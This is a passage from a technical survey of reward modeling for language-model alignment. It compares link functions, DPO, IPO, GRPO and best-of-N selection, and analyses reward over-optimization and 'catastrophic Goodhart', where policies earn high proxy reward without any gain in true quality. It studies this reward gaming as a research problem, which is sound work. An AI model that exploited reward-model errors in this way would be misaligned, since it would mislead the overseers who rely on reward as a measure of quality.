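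Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how one training step affects other responses. In an explicit reward model, raising the reward of one response mostly raises the rewards of others with similar hidden states, which often include paraphrases. An implicit reward depends more on the specific tokens, so raising it for one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

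They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards generalize poorly because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The models had to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3 percent of unseen pairs and the explicit model in 98.0 percent, even though the implicit model never generated a correct route itself.

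The data, loss and starting model were the same, so these differences come from how the reward is computed. Neither study tested another link function, so they can't show whether changing the link would have a larger or smaller effect.

### Hidden-state norms and the batch penalty

Hong and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss itself harms generalization by making the lengths (norms) of the hidden states vary too much. They call the result over-optimization, meaning that the reward model keeps improving on familiar data while it stalls or gets worse on unfamiliar data. This is closer to what Lambert calls overfitting.

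Their reasoning starts from the formula

reward = (length of w) × (length of h) × (cosine of the angle between them).

Since the length of w barely changes, training has to widen reward gaps by changing the hidden states. Hong and colleagues found that reward models trained this way had hidden-state norms that were more spread out, and that the norms shifted on unseen prompts and responses.

However, the dispersion is small compared with the norms. For a Llama-3.2-3B reward model, the plotted norms range only from about 90.75 to 92.75, and at a fixed angle this difference changes the reward by about 2 percent. Most of the variation in reward must then come from the angle, so dispersed norms look more like a symptom of poor generalization than its main cause.

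Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (average reward of all responses in the batch)².

As written, the penalty mainly fixes the overall level of the rewards and does little to limit the gaps between them. Differentiating it gives a gradient proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every response. A pair with rewards of 100 and −100 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The paper says the penalty restrains extreme rewards, but it bases this on a gradient proportional to each response's own reward.

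Its measured benefits don't depend on that explanation being correct. Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model to label 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models. They tested the trained reward models on new prompts, and on new prompts answered by four other language models. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the gold model, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order.

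| Base model | New prompts, plain loss | New prompts, with penalty | New prompts and response models, plain loss | New prompts and response models, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The loss of accuracy on responses from new models is much larger than the gain from the penalty. For the largest Qwen model, τ falls from 0.705 to 0.587 on these responses, which means the share of pairs in the right order falls from 85 to 79 percent. The penalty recovers about one of those six percentage points.

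Tests of other losses partly supported the idea that growing gaps between rewards cause the problem. A loss that pushes rewards further apart did worse than the plain loss in every test. A hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it reaches a set size, helped in some cases and hurt in others. Dividing each gap by the size of the two rewards did worst.

The penalty had a clearer effect on policy training. Hong and colleagues used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, to optimize a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the two Qwen 3B reward models. In the second half of training, the gold score stagnated with the plain reward model but kept rising with the penalized one.

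They then repeated the comparison using 8-billion-parameter reward models and Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a synthetic preference data set. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8 to 52.1 percent but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4 to 85.0 percent. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 70.2 percent with the penalty and 70.1 without it. The policy trained with the penalized reward model wrote much shorter answers, averaging 1,337 in length compared with 2,180. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0 percent, compared with 8.4.

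The plain 8B reward model was another team's published checkpoint, so other differences in training may have contributed to these results.

Hong and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of this checkpoint's hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions they fill. It was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, which is some evidence that unfamiliar responses spread into directions the labeled ones hardly used. With the penalty, the effective rank was about 33 on both.

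All these reward models except the hinge version were trained with some form of logistic loss. Correct labels also keep widening reward gaps under the probit and Cauchit links, though at different rates, so hidden states would probably spread under those links too. The study includes no measurements of this.

### Groups of responses that nobody compared

Sometimes the comparisons contain no information about which of two responses is better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers a prompt with two kinds of answers, those with step-by-step reasoning and those that give the result directly. Annotators compare step-by-step answers only with each other, to judge the logic, and direct answers only with each other, to judge concision.

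Adding M to the reward of every step-by-step answer and subtracting M from that of every direct one leaves the loss unchanged, whether M is 0.1 or 1,000, because each labeled pair lies within one group and keeps the same gap. The logistic, probit and Cauchit losses all depend only on these gaps, so none of them can determine M. The arbitrary constant for each prompt is undetermined for the same reason, but unlike that constant, M affects which response wins.

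Paes and colleagues list several ways such groups can arise. Developers may collect helpful answers in one batch and cautious refusals in another. They may compare answers that use a search tool only with each other. They may also let an AI label the easy pairs and send only the difficult ones to people.

In a trained reward model, the offset takes a definite value because the model scores both groups with shared parameters. Suppose that among step-by-step answers the longer one tends to win, and the model learns to give 0.01 points per word. If it applies the same weight to direct answers, a 300-word step-by-step answer starts 2.5 points ahead of a 50-word direct one, although nobody has compared the two kinds. Best-of-N could then choose step-by-step answers almost every time because of how the model happened to generalize. The link helps set the size of the weight, but whether it carries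 over to direct answers depends on the network.

Comparing answers across the groups determines the offset between them, but its size depends on the assumed link. If judges prefer a particular step-by-step answer to a particular direct one 99 percent of the time, the gap between the two is more than seven times as large under the Cauchit link as under the logistic, once their units match. Every other gap between the groups shifts with it. A single judgment across the groups would not give a finite offset, because it is necessarily unanimous.

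Paes and colleagues propose recording how strongly judges prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. This would help with gaps within each group, but it can't fix the offset between groups if judges still never compare responses across them.

### How much reward the comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how much true quality any policy can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K. In their model, every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that the expected gain over a policy that ignores reward is at most

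σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, the first of which uses the KL budget K. A standard inequality for normal variables limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing this over t gives a bound of σ√(2K).

The second bound depends on the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. Because gold rewards are independent, the data contains no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy therefore can do no better than picking the best of about 2pM random draws, and the largest of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

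With p = 1, the data limits the gain to 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37 percent. The KL budget at which the data becomes the tighter limit rises from 7.1 to 13.3 nats. Moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit set by the data, and with an imperfect reward model it risks over-optimization.

The ceiling applies however developers fit the reward, because the proof doesn't restrict how a policy uses the comparisons. A better link could therefore bring a policy closer to the ceiling but couldn't raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues state the result for noiseless labels and for labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, but the same argument works for independent errors under any link. To show that a policy can achieve a gain of the same order, they compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses.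 When labels are noisy, they score each response by the share of comparisons it wins, which requires no link.

They tested how the gain depends on M. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, then increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192.

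For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M), the predicted form, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than the predicted form when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels and the two larger proxies, the predicted form beat log M by a small but statistically significant margin. The pattern also held when an idealized version of KL-penalized training replaced best-of-N.

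These results are good evidence that the benefit of adding comparisons shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They also don't show whether the link function affects the peak, because every proxy used the logistic loss.

In the proof, a policy gains only by choosing responses that appear in the comparisons, but in the experiments the proxies had to recognize good responses to 128 test prompts they had never seen. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for this kind of generalization, but the model doesn't describe how a network achieves it. A network whose features transfer well could in principle exceed the ceiling, because real responses resemble one another and their rewards aren't independent.

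## What response selection and KL-regularized training do with the rewards

How much the link function matters depends on how developers use the reward model. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response whether it beats the next one by 0.1 points or by 30, but in KL-regularized training those two gaps can produce very different policies.

### Best-of-N depends only on order

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-N returns a response y when no two responses have the same reward:

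F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Here F(y) is the chance that one sample from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that all N samples score no higher than y. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which y never appears.

Only the order of the rewards affects this formula. If the two highest-scoring responses each have a 1 percent chance under the reference policy, best-of-100 returns the top one 63 percent of the time and the second 23 percent of the time, no matter how far apart their rewards are.

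Beirami and colleagues also prove that log N − (N − 1)/N, the usual formula for the KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original policy, is only an upper bound. If a prompt has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for N = 1,000. The formula is close when samples almost never repeat, as with long responses.

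In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) express the expected true quality of the chosen response in terms of reward ranks alone, so any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards leaves that expected quality unchanged. The highest ranks matter most. When the response is chosen from N = 64 samples, it comes from the top 1 percent of the reference policy's output, ranked by reward, 47 percent of the time.

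If judges had compared every response with the same reference response, each reward would be the inverse link applied to the rate at which judges preferred that response to the reference. Changing the link would change the spacing between rewards but not their order, so best-of-N would return the same response. The link can affect best-of-N only when it reorders responses, as in the earlier example where A and B swapped places because different chains of comparisons connected them to X. Training can also reorder responses by giving features different weights.

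*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only has to match the true reward up to an increasing transformation, because its purpose is to identify good responses. This is right for best-of-N, where Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal. The argument fails for methods that weigh reward against something else.

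A small change to best-of-N makes the size of the rewards matter again. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version that picks one of the N samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/temperature). As the temperature falls to zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-N. At a fixed positive temperature, it approaches the optimal policy of KL-penalized training as N grows.

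### KL-penalized training depends on size

If β is the weight on the KL penalty (the same constant as in DPO's implicit reward), the optimal policy has a simple form:

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues include the short proof. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ optimal policy).

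The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at the optimal policy.

For two responses A and B, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

policy(A)/policy(B) = reference(A)/reference(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

Each additional β of reward gap therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.72. KL-regularized training exponentiates reward differences that best-of-N ignores.

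Suppose A beats a reference response 99 percent of the time and B beats the same response 75 percent of the time. We scale the rewards so that a 75 percent win rate means a reward gap of 1, and set β = 1. The last column shows how often the optimal policy would produce A if these were the only two responses and the reference policy produced A 1 percent of the time.

| Reward | Gap between A and B | Factor in favor of A | Final share of A |
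|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.18 | 24 | 20% |
| Probit | 2.45 | 12 | 10% |
| Cauchit | 30.8 | 2 × 10^13 | nearly 100% |
| Preference rate itself | 0.24 | 1.27 | 1.3% |

The KL penalty is too small to offset the Cauchit reward gap in this example. Moving all the probability to a response that started at 1 percent incurs a penalty of only log 100, or 4.6 nats, while the reward gap is 30.8. Even if A were a trillion times less likely than B under the reference policy, the optimal policy would produce A 24 times as often as B.

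The factor in the last row is small partly because of the preference rate's scale. Going from 50 to 75 percent adds only 0.25 to the preference rate but 1 to each of the other rewards. Multiplying the preference rate by 4 corrects for this and raises the factor from 1.27 to 2.6, still far below the factors for the three links.

### Changing the unit and changing the shape

Multiplying both β and every reward by 10 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a developer could offset the Cauchit's large rewards with a larger β. For each reward, the next table uses the β at which the response with a 99 percent rate gains a factor of 24 over the one with a 75 percent rate. The other columns show the resulting factors for pairs elsewhere on the scale.

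| Reward | β | 75% over 50% | 99% over 75% | 99.9% over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2.7 | 24 | 8.2 |
| Probit | 0.77 | 3.7 | 24 | 4.4 |
| Cauchit | 9.7 | 1.1 | 24 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Preference rate itself | 0.075 | 28 | 24 | 1.1 |

The logistic and probit rows are now fairly similar. The Cauchit barely separates a response that wins 75 percent of the time from one that wins half the time, but it almost completely separates a 99.9 percent win rate from a 99 percent one. The preference rate has the opposite pattern. No choice of β can remove these differences, because β multiplies all the gaps by the same factor and the relative sizes of the gaps differ between links.

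#### Normalization in GRPO

Some training methods adjust the unit automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became well known through the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that this holds even if every prompt has its own constant and multiplier. *SetGRPO* (2026) notes that other transformations can change the normalized rewards.

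Changing the link is usually one of those other transformations. Take a group of four responses that beat a common reference response 50, 75, 90 and 99 percent of the time. Their advantages are:

| Reward | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1.16 | −0.51 | 0.13 | 1.54 |
| Probit | −1.25 | −0.46 | 0.25 | 1.47 |
| Cauchit | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.45 | 1.73 |
| Preference rate itself | −1.54 | −0.19 | 0.62 | 1.10 |

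With the Cauchit, the update lowers the probability of a response that wins 90% of the time, treating it much like the one that wins half the time. But normalization also limits the damage from an extreme reward. In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses and 3.87 for sixteen. A reward gap of 30 therefore can't dominate one GRPO update the way it dominates the exponential formula.

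In groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so GRPO uses only the order of the two rewards, and stretching them has no effect. Vojnovic and Yun show that the reward part of the objective amounts to maximizing the chance of beating a response from the previous policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that in larger groups, normalization adds a distortion that doesn't change steadily with group size and has no closed form.

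If a prompt has only two possible answers with fixed rewards, the size of the reward gap also cancels in very large groups. When the policy gives the answers probabilities q and 1 − q, the standard deviation of the rewards is the gap times √(q(1 − q)), so dividing by it removes the gap. With three or more answers, the division leaves the ratios between gaps unchanged, and those ratios depend on the link.

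GRPO's final policy doesn't follow the exponential formula. According to Vojnovic and Yun, its penalty is effectively the reverse KL divergence, measured from the reference policy to the trained one. Using the ordinary KL divergence and not dividing by the standard deviation would restore the usual RLHF optimum.

#### The same ranking with smaller gaps

Razin and colleagues tested how much the gaps between rewards matter when the ranking is perfect. They used ArmoRM as the true reward and made a second reward from it that ranked all responses identically but separated them less. They also trained five ordinary reward models on ArmoRM's labels. These models correctly ranked only 59 to 66 percent of response pairs from the initial policy. All the rewards were put on a common scale so that differences in units alone wouldn't determine the comparison.

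They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each reward. The true reward rose much more slowly when they trained on the perfectly ranked but compressed reward than when they trained on the less accurate reward models. Early in training, it rose faster with one learned reward model than with the true reward itself.

The variance of the reward among the policy's likely responses explains this. If those responses all score about the same, the training signal is weak. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance falls, the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the experiment, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers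 built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly.

No standard link produces the compressed reward, but the experiment confirms that a change with no effect on best-of-N can greatly slow policy training. Faster training isn't always better. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. The more accurate models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

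### Maximizing a function of the preference rate

The choice of reward can also be stated without a reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a general objective in which the policy maximizes

the average of Ψ(p(y over y′)) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the fixed distribution μ that produced the compared responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the preference rate p. The optimal policy has the same exponential form as before, with the average of Ψ over y′ in place of the reward.

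If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the preference rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, then Ψ(p(y over y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and the constant does not affect the policy. The objective therefore has the same optimum as DPO and as RLHF with a logistic reward model. If preferences instead follow the probit or Cauchit link, the same argument works with Ψ set to the inverse of that link.

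The log-odds have no upper limit, and neither do the inverses of the probit and Cauchit links. If y always beats y′, the optimal policy therefore gives y′ a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty β is.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets Ψ(p) = p. The reward of a response is then its average preference rate against μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. No reward gap can exceed 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

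Suppose there are only two responses, the first always beats the second, and μ and the reference policy choose each half the time. Their average win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, counting comparisons of a response with itself as ties. The optimal IPO policy produces the first response 62 percent of the time if β = 1 and 99.3 percent of the time if β = 0.1. The log-odds choice gives 100 percent in both cases.

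IPO doesn't need to estimate these averages. It trains directly on labeled pairs with the loss

(log[policy(winner)/policy(loser)] − log[reference(winner)/reference(loser)] − 1/(2β))².

The first two terms measure how far training has moved the odds toward the winner. The loss is smallest when this movement equals 1/(2β) and rises if the movement is larger. When judges disagree about a pair, the opposing labels partly cancel, so the policy moves less. Tang and colleagues point out that an explicit reward model trained with a squared loss also recovers the average preference rate, up to a constant, without any assumption about how judges choose.

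#### A disputed example

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also describe a case in which one strong preference leads DPO to favor the wrong response. Response 4 beats each of three others in 75 percent of comparisons. Response 1 beats response 2 in 99 percent of comparisons but loses to responses 3 and 4 in 75 percent. With β = 0.1, IPO favored response 4 and DPO favored response 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the 99 percent win rate.

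The log-odds can't explain this result if all pairs are equally common. Response 4 has both the higher average log-odds (0.82 versus 0.60) and the higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count determines the order of the rewards in a logistic fit. The result probably comes from the particular comparisons sampled or from the optimization. The example is therefore weak evidence for IPO, although the argument about certain preferences doesn't depend on it.

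### How often the extreme case arises

RLHF usually keeps reward gaps finite even when each pair has only one label, which makes every recorded preference look certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, regularization and early stopping, which smooth the trained reward model and so keep the KL penalty effective. Without them, the theory seems to predict that logistic training on such data would produce infinite gaps and make the penalty ineffective.

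DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeat the point and warn that DPO can converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. DPO can still benefit from early stopping, and a language model's shared parameters limit how freely it can fit each pair.

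The main demonstration of the failure has neither protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy with three possible responses, each with its own adjustable parameter. The data contained one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged to the top response for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. This confirms the limiting behavior, but developers rarely train for thousands of passes over the same labels.

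Stopping early keeps the gap finite, but it can still be large. In the earlier calculation for a single label, the logistic gap reached 6.9 at t = 1,000. At the optimal policy, this gap multiplies the odds by about 1,000 if β = 1 and by about 10^30 if β = 0.1. Whether early stopping is enough therefore depends on β as well as on the reward model.

### What IPO gives up

A bounded reward can't keep growing as a preference becomes more certain. If one response beats a reference response 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.99 percent of the time, KL-regularized training with the preference rate as the reward and β = 1 raises the second response's probability relative to the first by a factor of only 1.01. With the scaled logistic reward, the factor is 67.

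Lowering β doesn't solve this problem. Training would need a β of about 0.003 to favor a response with a 99.99 percent rate over one with a 99 percent rate by a factor of 24. At that β, it would also favor a response with a 75 percent rate over one with a 50 percent rate by a factor of about 10^35.

IPO treats the two responses almost alike. This matters little if the missing 1 percent comes from careless clicks, but if it comes from experts who noticed a dangerous error, the worse response may be 100 times as likely to cause harm.

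IPO's fixed target can also leave the worse response more likely than the better one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favors the loser strongly enough, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly when the IPO loss is zero. With β = 0.1, the target is to multiply the winner's odds against the loser by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference policy made the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner, the loser would still be almost seven times as likely after training. Differences this large are common between long responses, because a response's log probability is a sum over all its tokens. A working KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference policy in this way, so the result is a problem only when the reference policy is wrong.

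*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. If training made both the winner and the loser ten times less likely, the loss wouldn't change, and the probability they lost could go to responses nobody has judged.

#### The effect of which responses judges compare

IPO rewards also depend on μ. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B 75 percent of the time, and B beats a poor response C 99 percent of the time. A then beats C 99.7 percent of the time. If nearly all the comparisons are against C, the rewards of A and B differ by less than 0.007, and with β = 0.1 the policy favors A over B by a factor of only 1.07. If μ is half A and half B, the factor is 12. Under the log-odds choice, the factor does not change with μ.

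Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that IPO still keeps responses in the right order for any μ if preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity, which Chawla and colleagues tested on language models, holds for all preferences that follow an increasing link. Without it, changing μ can move the best response to almost any position in the ranking, even if the preferences contain no cycles.

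The bound on the reward applies to one round of training. Developers often repeat the process, using the latest policy to generate new comparisons and sometimes making it the new reference policy. With β = 1, one round can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 2.7, but ten rounds with a new reference each time can change them by a factor of as much as 22,000. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated training can make the policy collapse toward a few responses when preferences are strongly transitive, and oscillate when preferences are cyclic. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

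## Heavy-tailed reward errors and over-optimization

In reward modeling, "heavy tail" can describe either the link or the reward model's error. Developers choose the link before training, and its tail is an assumption about how often judges pick the worse response when the reward gap is large. The error is the difference between learned reward and true quality across the responses that the reference policy produces. Its tail is a property of the finished model and depends on the data, the network and the training as well as the link.

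A heavy-tailed link function doesn't imply heavy-tailed reward errors, or vice versa. A reward model fitted with the light-tailed probit link could still give far too high a reward to a few strange responses, and one fitted with the heavy-tailed Cauchit link could have only small errors. The main theory of how tails cause over-optimization is about the reward model's error.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence

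In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can earn arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. The favored responses each earn more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

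(c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)),

where P(U > t) is the original probability of a reward above t. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold pushes the KL divergence toward zero while the gain in reward remains.

The table shows this calculation for c = 10 with a heavy tail and an exponential tail. Average reward rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and 10 with the exponential tail, regardless of the threshold.

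| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL divergence if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL divergence if P(U > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

A language model can follow such a policy because its token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed quantity can barely rise when the KL divergence is close to zero. Therefore, if true utility is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, reward can grow without limit while utility stays at about the reference policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

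By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of true utility V, loosening the KL penalty raises true utility, without limit if utility has no upper bound. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so the policy favors good responses as strongly as it would with no error.

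This argument requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite. For Gaussian error, it is finite at every β. For Laplace or logistic error, which also count as light-tailed, the average is infinite when β is less than or equal to the scale of the error, and no optimal policy exists. The published theorem omits this exception.

The low-KL policies are also only one family of high-reward policies. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence, which may still improve utility. They worry more about training that holds KL divergence at a target, because they expect it to reduce the policy's ordinary quality to make its rare exploits more extreme.

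Penalizing the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence could close the loophole, because the Rényi divergence penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this penalty and proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for tails such as exp(−√t), where a KL limit can fail. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 18.4 nats as the threshold rises, while the KL divergence falls toward zero.

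### How heavy reward tails look in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia rewards on random tokens and the Starling rewards on Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's.

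Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences with high Starling rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under Llama was about exp(−1340). A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 points of reward. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its inputs.) The search therefore found no way to gain much reward at low KL divergence, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

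Li, Qian and Mou (2026) later found a similar result in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They had Llama-3.2-1B complete partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored 5,000 completions of each partial solution with Skywork-Reward-V2. In the two examples they plot, the bulk of the score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to construct heavy tails for their own experiments.

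However, estimates of tail shape are fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied scores from a toxicity classifier, not a reward model. The tail index is positive for heavy tails and near zero for exponential or normal ones. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000.

Zhou also found indices of 0.9 to 1.2 for four language models when the scores were probabilities between 0 and 1. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and looked further into the tail, the indices were between −0.18 and 0. The log-odds transformation is the inverse of the logistic link, so this is a real example of a score's scale changing how heavy its tail appears.

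All of these studies measured the tail of the score, not of the error. A light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the score heavy-tailed too. But light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality are not independent, so responses with the largest errors also tend to be worse.

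### What best-of-N finds at extreme scores

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but error tails still affect how good the top-ranked response is. Gui and colleagues analyze the case where the score equals true quality plus an independent error, and quality is bounded. An extreme score can come from a good response with a large error or from a poor response with an even larger one. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow.

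The next table applies their formula to a case where half of the sampled responses are correct (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0). Each entry is the chance that a response with a given score is correct, with the errors in their standard forms.

| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82% | 97% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
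| Logistic | 65% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% | 51% |

A larger N raises the winning score, which moves the selection to the right in the table. With Gaussian error, the selected response becomes almost certain to be correct. With Laplace or logistic error, accuracy levels off because each extra unit of error reduces the probability by about the same factor. With Student-t error, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an extreme score carries almost no information and accuracy returns to the average.

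For Student-t errors in this setup, Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy peaks at N = 5 with 1 degree of freedom, N = 11 with 3, and N = 22 to 24 with 5. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes where accuracy peaks. Gui and colleagues also prove that drawing more samples never lowers expected quality if the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for Gaussian, Laplace and logistic errors.

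Simulations tested the theory in 162 settings, which combined nine types of error, six correlations between score and quality, and three distributions of quality. Each setting used 20,000 sets of candidates and values of N up to 512. Of the 54 settings that best matched the theory's assumptions, quality clearly declined at large N in 24. These were exactly the settings where the errors followed a Student-t distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom.

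A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory predicts it will eventually fall.

Because of this delay, testing a finite set of candidates can't rule out a decline at larger N. Suppose only one response in 100,000 receives a heavy-tailed error and the rest receive Gaussian ones. Up to N = 512, the heavy-tailed errors change expected quality by at most about 0.5 percent of its range, yet Gui and colleagues prove that quality eventually returns to the average.

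### When the size of the error depends on quality

Gaussian error is safe in this theory only if it is equally large for good and bad responses. Gui and colleagues prove that if poor responses have the most variable scores, best-of-N approaches the worst quality level as N grows. At an extreme score s, the spread of the errors changes the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while true quality changes it only in proportion to s. When N is large enough, best-of-N therefore favors the responses with the widest errors, even if their average score is low.

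They simulated this at the same six correlations. When errors were larger for poor responses, quality clearly declined in four of the six settings, and in the worst one best-of-N became worse than picking at random. One of these four settings had a rank accuracy of 83 percent, which is the share of response pairs the score ordered correctly. When errors were larger for good responses, quality peaked at the largest N in all six settings.

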